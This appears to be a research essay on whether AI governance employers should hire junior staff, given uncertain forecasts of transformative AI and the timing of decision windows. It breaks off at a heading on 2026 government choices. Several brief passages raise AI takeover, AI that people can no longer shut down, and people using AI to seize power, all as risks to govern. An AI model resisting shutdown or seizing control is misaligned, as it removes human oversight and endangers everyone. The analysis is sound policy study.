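# When AI governance decisions will be made and what today's junior policy hires will be worth

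## The case for senior hires and the reply from timing

AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that affect how people build and use artificial intelligence. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that about ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was then trying to found. Ord says it now has hundreds of practitioners. In a field this small, a single appointment can matter, and so can the choice between hiring someone who is useful now and someone who will be useful later.

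A think tank that can afford one more salary could choose a senior hire or a junior one. A senior hire is an experienced professional who can do influential policy work soon after joining, such as a former committee staffer who already knows which clauses of a bill are negotiable and whom to call about them. A junior hire has roughly zero to three years of relevant experience. A funder faces the same choice on a larger scale, because it can also support the junior pipeline, meaning the fellowships, training and entry-level posts that bring new people into the field. A junior hire who starts work in 2026 at age 24 and stays in the field will be mid-career (roughly eight to twenty years into working life) from 2034 to 2046, between the ages of 32 and 44.

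Whether that is soon enough depends largely on when transformative AI arrives. Ord uses the term for AI capable enough to change civilisation. His examples are AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, AI that could take over from humanity if its goals diverged from ours, and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He chose this threshold because many plans need to produce results before AI reaches it. Nobody knows the arrival date, the year in which such AI will first exist, so it makes more sense to spread probability over many years than to pick one.

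Automated AI research, in which AI systems do AI research and development with little or no human work, is a separate milestone from transformative AI. It could come first and quickly lead to transformative AI. The two still need separate forecasts, but much of the argument about hiring conflates them.

### The argument for hiring senior people

The case against spending the salary on the 24-year-old is short:

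1. Transformative AI will arrive within a few years.
2. The governance choices that matter most come before it arrives, or as it arrives.
3. A junior hire needs longer than that to gain influence.
4. So a junior hire made today is worth little.

The view that very little time remains has serious defenders. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, expects AI capabilities to start improving much faster within a year or two, as AI systems begin to automate AI research, and wants immediate action. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) in a May interview that forecasters with good records gave about a 10% chance that AI research would begin to be automated this year. He also cited Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who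 put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

Both of Todd's figures concern automated AI research, so premise 1 requires a further step. Todd says that once AI can do AI research, each company could deploy the equivalent of about ten million researchers and might fit five years of progress into one. If that is right, transformative AI would probably follow soon after. But even if we accept Clark's figure, there is a 40% chance that AI research will not have been automated by the start of 2029.

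Premise 2 is a claim about decision windows, the periods in which a consequential governance choice is open and people in the right posts can change it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that the US Congress of 2027 and 2028 may sit during the two most important years AI will ever have. The 24-year-old will be 25 and 26 in those years, and she might be drafting background notes for someone who briefs a senator's staff.

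Premise 3 generalises from her position two years in, when she is still some way from the senator. It holds that her influence curve (how much she can affect governance decisions in each year after joining) starts low and stays low until the important windows have shut. Qureshi likewise stresses that a senior government official can influence far more than a fresh graduate. Todd doesn't conclude that organisations should stop hiring graduates. He thinks people can enter policy roles within a couple of months, and that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest arrival date.

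A little notation makes the logic easier to check. Let *a* be the number of years from 2026 to the arrival of transformative AI. Let *g* be the number of years after arrival for which the decision window stays open, so that *g* is zero if the window closes at arrival and negative if it closes earlier. Let *r* be the number of years the recruit needs to gain influence. She can affect the decision only if

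*a* + *g* ≥ *r*

If the premises hold, *a* is small (premise 1), *g* is zero or less (premise 2), and *r* is larger than *a* (premise 3), so *a* + *g* is less than *r* and she misses the window. For instance, if transformative AI arrives in 2029 and she needs eight years, the window would have to stay open until 2034, five years after arrival, for her to do much about it.

So the argument is valid, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But the conclusion is a little narrower than it looks. A junior hire who is "worth little" in its sense could still do three years of useful junior work. The conclusion also concerns only the junior hire. To get from it to "hire the senior person", one has to add that such a person exists, would take the job and would be effective in time. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 people who had on average 15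 years of experience in technology, policy, law and other professions. They called entering AI safety, a field that overlaps with AI governance, the most complicated career move they had made. Thirteen interviews can't show how long the adjustment takes, but they do suggest that long experience in another field doesn't by itself make someone a senior hire in the sense above.

### What short timing does to training and long preparation

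The usual argument for the junior pipeline counts a whole career as the benefit, so the case for senior hires is a direct challenge to it. Asya Bergal makes the usual argument from a funder's perspective in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. She works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), on a team that gave over $150 million in 2025 to bring more people into work on preventing global catastrophes, now mostly those connected with AI. In its simple version, the argument is that you could spend some time on the work yourself, or spend the same time bringing an equally talented friend into it for the rest of their life, which nearly doubles your lifetime impact.

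If a person with 30 working years left spends one of them recruiting a friend, the two then contribute 29 years each, or 58 in all, against 30 if the recruiter had carried on working. If only the next three years count, the pair contribute two years each, or four against three, which is a much smaller gain. If the friend also needs two years to become useful, the pair contribute only two years in total against three, and recruiting was a mistake. Over the longer horizon, those two years of learning hardly matter, because the pair still contribute 56 years against 30.

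In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, and 60% listed a programme or organisation that the team was funding among the top four influences on their path. This is evidence that recruitment programmes redirect careers, but it doesn't show whether the recruits will matter in time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* raised this worry about short timelines. Bergal conceded that it has some force for programmes aimed at high-school students, but answered that many other newcomers do useful work within a year. Her answer shortens *r* because it is about how fast people rise, and it would hold even if transformative AI came early and every important decision came before it.

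The same premises weigh against long preparation for anyone. Suppose the 24-year-old is considering a six-year doctorate. On an ordinary view of careers, she can expect to do roughly the same amount of good each year until, say, 60. The doctorate takes six of those 36 years, and it makes up for that time if she is at least 20% more effective in the remaining 30. On this view, it is sensible to accept some low-impact years early on in order to train.

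If most of what she could ever contribute depends on decisions made in the next one to four years, no increase in her later effectiveness can make up for being a student until 2032, when she graduates aged 30. Chances to influence those decisions may also arise without much warning, which would make any fixed plan a handicap. She would do better to prepare broadly, take a post near where decisions are made and be ready to drop what she is doing.

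The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is a helpful comparison. Some of the people who mattered in those first months had spent years on pandemic plans that few others had cared about. Others had no special preparation but were well placed and moved fast. This favours being in position when a crisis comes over being halfway through a credential. It less clearly favours being older. If some AI policy problems are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, a 24-year-old who skips the doctorate and learns one of them thoroughly might be the right person for the job. One can therefore accept premises 1 and 2 in full, reject six-year preparation, and still hire her.

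### Late arrival and continuing decisions

There are two ways to reply that the recruit has more time. They are objections to different premises, but they are easy to confuse because in both she reaches a useful post while an important choice is still open.

The late-arrival reply is that transformative AI may take much longer than a few years, so premise 1 is false or at least far too confident. Ord argues this in *Broad Timelines*. His median arrival date is 2038, when the recruit would be 36 and twelve years into her career, with a very wide spread on either side. He uses that spread to estimate the value of slow projects, which is the part that matters for hiring. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect on the world, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. So a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would have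 had if he had ignored AI timelines.

Ord lists training promising students in AI governance among the kinds of work that are slow to produce results, along with doctorates and rising through government. The same discount applies to this training, but a recruit may need more than five years, and the discount grows with the time she needs. Attrition, the share of recruits who leave the field or stop working on its aims each year, also makes waiting less worthwhile.

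He also concedes that AI governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises leverage, or how much one unit of influence changes the outcome at a given time. In some cases, he thinks, this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that, overall, when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they take AI timelines into account. Talking to Wiblin in August 2026, he agreed that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages, including that it targets the period when society is least prepared, but he rejected blanket advice to do nothing else. That seems about right given his own numbers, which count against the claim that a junior hire is worth little but don't show that she is worth more than a senior one.

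The continuing-decisions reply accepts premise 1, that transformative AI may well come in 2028 or 2029, but rejects premise 2 because people will go on making consequential choices about AI afterwards. Leicht argues along these lines in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. He thinks AI capabilities are growing rapidly and sees a fairly clear path to AI that does human-level economic work at scale. But he thinks the gravest consequences may come only after that, as AI moves on to superhuman planning, research and innovation. Human-level work at scale would probably count as transformative AI, which would put his dangerous period after its arrival. If the threshold were superhuman research instead, the same period would fall before arrival, and his point would no longer contradict premise 2.

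Many decisions could remain after transformative AI arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the risk that whoever controls superintelligent AI seizes power, the dangers of new destructive technologies, and the need for new norms and laws. Rodriguez and Cox describe a more concrete case, the Plan A proposal of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In that scenario, economic growth reaches about 85% by 2032–33, when the recruit is 30 or 31, so transformative AI has plainly arrived. Yet nations still limit growth through tradable caps on computing power, and they pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when she is just entering mid-career. The scenario describes a coherent world in which transformative AI arrives early and she can still do useful work later in her career, though it can't show that governments will behave this way. One difficulty for her is that only 8% of Americans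 in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37.

Ord doesn't make the continuing-decisions reply. He expects arrival to disrupt plans that mature after it, which comes close to granting premise 2. Leicht's point doesn't require a late arrival. So either reply can be right even if the other is wrong, as shown by the recruit's age when the decision window closes. The dates in the table are illustrative.

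| Arrival of transformative AI | Window closes at arrival | Window closes ten years after arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2029 | 27, three years in | 37, thirteen years in |
| 2038 | 36, twelve years in | 46, twenty-two years in |

The senior-hire argument describes the top-left cell. Moving down the table is the late-arrival reply, and moving right is the continuing-decisions reply.

The move to the right depends on conditions that the move down does not. Human staff must still be able to affect choices once AI can do most of their work. The early choices must also go well enough that later ones can be made. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can, and after a takeover the recruit would have no committee to advise. Finally, the decisions must stay open for enough calendar years. If AI compresses five years of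 progress into one, governments might face many choices after arrival and settle all of them, well or badly, before she turns 29.

Only the sum *a* + *g* matters, so she doesn't need a whole decade from either source. If transformative AI arrives in 2031 and governments are still arguing over the rules for it in 2034, she will be eight years into her career by then.

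## How uncertain the arrival date of transformative AI is

The inequality *a* + *g* ≥ *r* treats the time until transformative AI arrives, *a*, as a single number, but employers have only other people's forecasts of it. A forecaster's median is only the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not, though employers may be tempted to plan as if it were the arrival date.

Suppose a forecaster's median date for transformative AI is 2030, the decision window closes at arrival, and a recruit needs until 2034 to gain influence. Half of the forecaster's probability lies after 2030. If nearly all of that half falls in 2031 and 2032, the recruit will almost certainly be too late. If much of it falls in the 2040s, she has a fair chance of being in time. An employer should act differently on these two forecasts, even though their medians are the same. The employer needs to know the chance, for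 each year of her career, that transformative AI has not yet arrived, and a median gives that chance for only one year.

Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought uses the forecast of Kokotajlo, a leading defender of early dates, to show how much uncertainty a median leaves out. Kokotajlo's forecast is for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". He considers 2028 the single most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

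Ord also splits this distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for January 2037 or later. The recruit turns 35 in 2037. So an employer who, that March, had fully accepted Kokotajlo's forecast would still have given her about a one in four chance of getting that far into her career before transformative AI arrived.

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He also gives a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years. Together, these estimates imply a probability of about 10% by 2029, 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2038. A straight line between the last two points gives roughly a third by 2034, when the recruit enters mid-career. On Ord's view, then, she has about a two in three chance of reaching mid-career before transformative AI exists.

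### What each forecast is of

Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will reach a given level of ability, while Ord forecasts when it will also be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This difference could explain some of the eight years between their medians.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario and includes Kokotajlo, separates the milestones more finely. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher can take over AI research as a whole, so it most closely matches automated AI research. Kokotajlo's distribution above is for the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

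In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update: Uplift and Revenue* (2026), a third member, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of its arrival at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model had produced 70% and nearly 90% for those dates, which he thought was too confident.

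By November the group's forecasts had moved much earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their newest forecasts, which say that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 and that Top-Expert-Dominating AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030.

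Some leaders of AI laboratories give similar dates for general AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that he expects it in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis predicts AGI by 2028* (2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) explains. This is a demanding standard for ability, but a system could meet it without any change in the wider world. He has admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people would almost certainly exist by 2030.

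The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives far later dates. In April and May 2026, its panel forecast when companies will be able to buy AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with strong records on other forecasting questions.

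But 2050 is the answer to a conditional question. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and dated it on the assumption that this happens. On that assumption they put 25% on its arriving by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying through by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the year of even odds is in the late 2050s. (This treats the medians of separate answers as one person's beliefs, so it's only approximate.)

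Forecasts of transformative AI can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts isn't sure why the answers are 56 years apart. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a similar but smaller gap. In July 2026, its question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

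The table turns these dates into points in the recruit's career.

| Year | Her age | Years in | Career stage | Forecast centred there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 25 | 1 | Junior | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody slows development (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |
| 2028–29 | 26–27 | 2–3 | Junior | Human-level cognition (Hassabis) |
| 2030 | 28 | 4 | Between junior and mid-career | AI as good as top experts (Kokotajlo, March 2026) |
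| 2032 | 30 | 6 | Between junior and mid-career | First general AI system (Metaculus) |
| 2038 | 36 | 12 | Mid-career | Transformative AI (Ord) |
| 2042 | 40 | 16 | Mid-career | Machines better and cheaper at every task (AI Impacts survey) |
| 2050 | 48 | 24 | Past mid-career | General AI, if it comes before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute experts) |

Only the 2038 row is a forecast of transformative AI itself. The 2027 row could still be bad news for her, because a Superhuman AI Researcher might bring transformative AI soon afterwards, though how soon is uncertain. In August, Halstead simulated the gap between an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, capping it at two, five or ten years in some runs and leaving it uncapped in others. He thought a gap of more than five years would be quite unlikely once AI also speeds up the design of chips.

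### Whether disagreement calls for a broad distribution

Ord concludes that nearly everyone should hold a broad distribution, for two reasons. The first is that smart, informed people from different fields still give estimates that differ by decades. To hold a narrow range, you would have to think it very unlikely that any of them sees things more clearly than you do, but a real peer would do so half the time.

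Ord's second argument is that the forecasters are unsure. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions overlapped a lot. Ord thinks a mixture of the three is a reasonable forecast, which for equal weights means averaging their probabilities for each year. Among the leading forecasts that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

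The second argument seems stronger the more the disagreement comes from differing definitions. People who are predicting different events may not disagree at all, and a survey whose answers shift by 56 years depending on the wording is weak evidence for any date. But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, because Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and the same definition of the Automated Coder, and their medians in April were still two years apart.

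A more serious reply is that the forecasters aren't equally reliable, because recent evidence has favoured those who predict early dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated that progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and Todd had underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to 18.

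The Forecasting Research Institute panel forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. If these experts, who put general AI in 2050, underestimate progress this much within the current year, an employer has good reason to give their long-range dates less weight.

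The largest recent shift in forecasts came after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's November update. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also warns against plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later.

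Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives evidence of slower progress, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could do with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. METR's estimate was about Anthropic, but Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hadn't released any of comparable quality. Both could be right about the companies they looked at, in which case the faster company would matter more for the arrival date, since one developer is enough to create transformative AI.

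Even the case for an early Automated Coder depends on numbers that nobody knows well. In August the AI Futures Project described a simple model based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now *u*, doubles its excess over one every *d* months, and has to reach *U*, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

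Kokotajlo's central estimates of *u* = 2, *d* = 5 and *U* = 20 give a wait of about 21 months, until spring 2028. Lowering *u* to 1.04, which he regards as roughly a lower bound, extends the wait to about 44 months, until spring 2030. Lowering *d* to 3.5, a figure drawn from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves the date to late 2027. Changing a single input can therefore move the date by about two years, even for a milestone that comes well before transformative AI.

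Kokotajlo's published medians have also been unstable. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his median as 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 that August, and December 2030 in January 2026. That spring he brought his median about 18 months closer, and by November he was saying that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027. A year earlier, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had declared in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that general AI was not coming in Trump's second term. Forecasters should change their minds on new evidence, but if a median can move about three years later and back again within 19 months, it would be odd to treat the latest one as accurate to within a year.

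Transformative AI could also take decades to arrive. In his interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd described a scenario in which the current approach to AI stops producing gains fairly soon, adding computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades. Fast progress in 2026 is some evidence against this scenario but can't rule it out, because the scenario depends on what happens when growth in computing power slows.

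An employer could reasonably take the reply seriously without fully accepting it. Suppose she gives equal weight to Ord's distribution, which gives about a 54% chance of arrival after January 2037, and Kokotajlo's from March, which gives 24%. The combined chance is 39%. Now suppose the later evidence persuades her to put 80% of the weight on a much earlier forecast that gives only 5%, and 20% on Ord's. The combined chance is still about 15%. The forecasts concern different events and the 5% is made up, so these figures are only illustrative. Recent evidence can therefore cut the recruit's chances by more than half, but they would be close to zero only if the employer were also nearly certain that Ord is wrong.

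Until August, the AI Futures Project's members had not agreed on whether their forecasts assumed no deliberate slowdown. They then chose to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and not to estimate how likely a slowdown is. This is sensible for studying the technology, but an AI governance organisation may be hiring people partly to bring about a slowdown. If governments or companies do slow development, transformative AI will arrive later and the recruit will have more time. The published dates are therefore somewhat too early for a hiring decision, by an amount that depends on how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

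## Which governance decisions come before, during and after transformative AI

Whether *a* + *g* ≥ *r* holds depends partly on the arrival date and partly on *g*, the number of years a decision stays open after arrival, which varies by decision. Congress might settle the rules for auditing AI companies in 2027, but it may be decades before anyone needs to decide who owns sunlight collected in orbit. The same recruit could be too late to influence the audit rules but early for the decision about sunlight.

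A decision window opens once the people with the power to decide roughly understand the choice and are willing to act. It closes when they commit themselves, or when events or other people take the choice away. The table sorts the main decisions on that basis.

| Decision | When it opens | What could close it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety laws and outside audits for AI developers | Already open | A federal law that stops states from legislating, or weak first rules that become the norm |
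| Limits on automated AI research | Already open | AI systems doing most of the research |
| Emergency controls, and whether to pause | When a dangerous system or an agreed threshold appears | A rival close behind, or AI that people can no longer shut down |
| Who controls the most capable systems | Already open, probably fiercest near arrival | One group with enough power to ignore everyone else |
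| Legal status of digital minds | Mostly after arrival | Owners who profit from AI systems without rights |
| Claims on space resources | Treaties now, large claims after arrival | The first large claims |
| Distribution of wealth and power | Mostly after arrival | One country or company pulling far ahead |

Safety laws and audits can start before transformative AI arrives because the companies and models they would cover already exist. Legislators can also amend them afterwards, so a recruit who misses the first version may still work on a later one. Limits on automated AI research leave less room for delay. If such research begins in 2028 and produces transformative AI in 2030, a limit meant to prevent the speed-up has to be in force by 2028, and *g* is minus two. People who could press for the limit also lose their bargaining power at about that time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence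 Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that machine-learning researchers could band together and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain red lines. They warn that the researchers will lose most of this influence once AI has automated their work.

Years in advance, a government can give itself the power to shut down a dangerous model or pause AI development, but someone still has to decide during the transition whether to use it. The contest over who controls the most capable systems could also be decided around the time transformative AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company before any AI could do so alone, since a takeover is easier when the AI is helping people who already have some power. Nobody else could then use a later, more capable AI to take that power back, because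 the same people would control that AI too.

These choices might also come very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If the last century had run at ten times its speed, they write, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People wouldn't think any faster, and most elections would still happen only every few years. To help in a crisis like that, the recruit would already have to be in the right post.

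After transformative AI arrives, there will be decisions to make about digital minds, space and inequality that sound remote today. Digital minds are AI systems whose interests may matter morally, and the law might one day let them own property, refuse tasks or vote. If every running copy could vote, the system that copied itself fastest would gain most of the political power. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first country or company to build industry in space could far outgrow everyone on Earth without fighting anyone. If human labour earns a much smaller share of income, most of the rest will go to owners of capital and land, and everyone else will find it hard to catch up by working.

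MacAskill and Moorhouse call such developments "grand challenges", and their list also includes AI takeover, new weapons and damage to the public's ability to reason. If they are right, the recruit would still have plenty to decide after arrival, but she might not have long to decide it. They reject the view that everything depends on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue aims compatible with ours. On that view she would have little left to decide, because people who fail at alignment lose control for good and people who succeed can have AI solve their other problems. Ten years of upheaval starting in 2030 would last until she was 38, well into mid-career, but if the same upheaval took two years, it would be over when she was 30.

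### Leicht's case for the years after human-level AI

Leicht argues that the most important time for AI policy will fall between the wide deployment of human-level AI and the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in planning, research and innovation. He reasons that building superintelligence will probably take so much computing hardware and electricity that a developer would struggle to hide it, so a capable state could set conditions on the work, decide whether companies or governments do it, or forbid it.

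He thinks states won't use that power yet, for two reasons. Voters and politicians will accept drastic measures only after AI has visibly disrupted work and politics. Until then, nobody will know enough about where the technology is heading to write sensible rules for what comes next. He therefore thinks most of today's attempts to work out policies for superintelligence will focus on the wrong things.

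If that's correct, the senior hire loses some of her advantage over the 24-year-old. The senior hire can start work immediately, but neither of them can do much on the largest questions until human-level AI is in wide use.

Leicht says his argument doesn't apply if human-level AI leads to a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that superintelligence arrives almost at once. He expects the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence to last years at least, because businesses will be slow to adopt the technology, researchers will need new breakthroughs and companies will have to build more computing capacity. But many people who expect transformative AI very soon also expect a rapid explosion, so the argument won't convince the people who most need persuading. If automated AI research fits five years of progress into one, as Todd says it might, a gap that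 would last four years at today's pace would last less than ten months.

Even on Leicht's view, the recruit gets only a little more time. If companies deploy human-level AI widely in 2029 and superintelligence follows in 2033, the crucial period ends when she is 31 and seven years into her career. She might be a capable deputy by then, but she would be mid-career only if the gap between the two were slightly longer or began slightly later.

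He also worries that governments will handle the period badly. Mass unemployment among office workers could lead to radical and ill-judged laws. Countries without access to the best AI might fear falling behind for good, and some might go to war while they still had a chance. Officials would receive so many warnings that they would struggle to pick out the important ones. His advice for now is to prepare for the jobs shock, spread access to AI more widely between countries and build governments' understanding of the technology, partly by getting people who already understand it into government posts. He doesn't say these people should be junior, but someone who joins a ministry in 2026 would at least know how the ministry works when the shock comes.

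Public concern may be arriving earlier than Leicht's argument requires. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the US midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined AI with data centres, so some voters may have been thinking mainly about data centre construction near their homes. Still, if politicians become willing to take drastic measures in 2027, before human-level AI is widely deployed, the window will open sooner and may close sooner too, which would help the senior hire.

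### A convention that lasts one month

One proposal would deliberately create an opportunity to make governance decisions late in AI development. The United States would promise now to pause frontier AI development for one month and hold an international convention when AI reaches an agreed threshold. An expert panel would decide when AI had crossed the threshold, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates, although the United States would probably have the final say. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

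Politicians find it hard to respond to a gradual change, and a threshold would give them a definite moment to act. By then they would have better evidence than they have today, and AI could help with the drafting. A country with a lead of several months could also stop for a month without losing its lead.

The plan works best if the transition takes months or a few years. If it takes days or weeks, the important changes may happen before the delegates arrive, unless companies have agreed to stop automatically at the threshold. If it takes decades, ordinary politics is enough. It's also unclear why the United States would obey the treaties if it later became far stronger than everyone else. The proposal suggests that the treaties could include their own means of enforcement, such as moving further AI development into an international project, but nobody has worked out the details.

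For the recruit, the month would be years away, but it probably wouldn't come long after arrival. The threshold has to come before AI poses a serious risk of takeover and before one country has pulled far ahead, so *g* would be close to zero or negative. She would be three years into her career if AI crossed the threshold in 2029, and ten years in if it did so in 2036. She couldn't gain influence during the month itself, but she might contribute to the drafts before the delegates met, since people drafting a new country's constitution often do most of their work before the convention begins.

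### How early choices can bind later ones

A chance to shape late decisions is worth little to the recruit if earlier choices have already determined what people can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse make much of the case that important decisions will come late, but also that early ones will constrain them. For example, the norms countries are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many armed drones they build later. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement had stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. If a treaty signed in 2027 lasted as long, the recruit would be in her eighties before it was replaced.

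Appointments can have a similar effect. Political leaders and chief executives usually serve for years, and replacing one can take months, so the people in charge when a fast transition begins may still be in charge when it ends. Helping a responsible candidate into office beforehand could therefore have more influence than giving excellent expert advice midway through.

Training people takes time as well, and here the same reasoning favours the recruit. If people still make the decisions after superintelligence arrives, they will rely partly on what they already know, and they may not be able to learn the background once events are moving quickly. An organisation that wants informed 35-year-olds in the 2030s can't wait until then to start teaching them. (Whether AI could take over their work is a separate matter.)

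Some agreements may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. A homeowner can buy insurance against lightning until lightning strikes the house. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this logic to the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other, and that the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one unit. Suppose also that each cares about the logarithm of what it controls, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If *p* is a country's chance of winning, the guaranteed amount it would value as highly as the gamble is

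10,000^*p*

At even odds, that is 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000, fifty times as much, so both should want the deal.

If the United States becomes 95% sure of winning, the smallest share it would accept rises to about 6,300 units, so it would refuse an equal split and China could get at most about 3,700. At 99%, China could get no more than about 880. An equal split appeals to both sides only while the American chance of winning is between roughly 8% and 92%. Some deal remains possible until the outcome is certain, but the likely loser's best terms get worse as the gap widens. A diplomat who becomes influential after one side has pulled ahead would have much less to negotiate over.

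The calculation assumes that both countries agree on the odds and would keep their word. The second assumption is harder to accept, because a country that becomes strong enough to take everything has good reason to break the deal. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace and punish small breaches along the way, much as arms-control treaties have relied on satellites and inspections. They could also agree to share only certain resources, or only for a fixed period. The paper rates deals between great powers as the most promising kind and also the least tractable. A reader commenting on the shorter version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objects that stronger parties have often broken earlier agreements.

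Negotiators of early deals also can't assign rights and duties for technologies and political arrangements that nobody has imagined, and they may commit their successors to something foolish. Forethought therefore proposes safeguards, such as limits on the share of future resources that anyone can stake and ways to void deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. People would still have to decide later whether to void a deal and what should replace it.

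The strongest reason to discount governance decisions made after transformative AI arrives is that people may be unable to make them, because of a takeover or because the transition lasted only weeks. An employer who puts the chance of this at 50% should halve the value she places on those decisions. She should also give more weight to early work that makes such outcomes less likely, because every later decision depends on avoiding them. But she would need to be nearly certain of such an outcome to give later decisions no value.

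### What governments had settled by December 2026

If early choices bind later ones, it matters what governments are choosing now and how hard those choices would be to undo. The three sets of choices from 2026 most likely to be decisive are a White House accord with AI companies, American state laws and a new dialogue between the United States and China.

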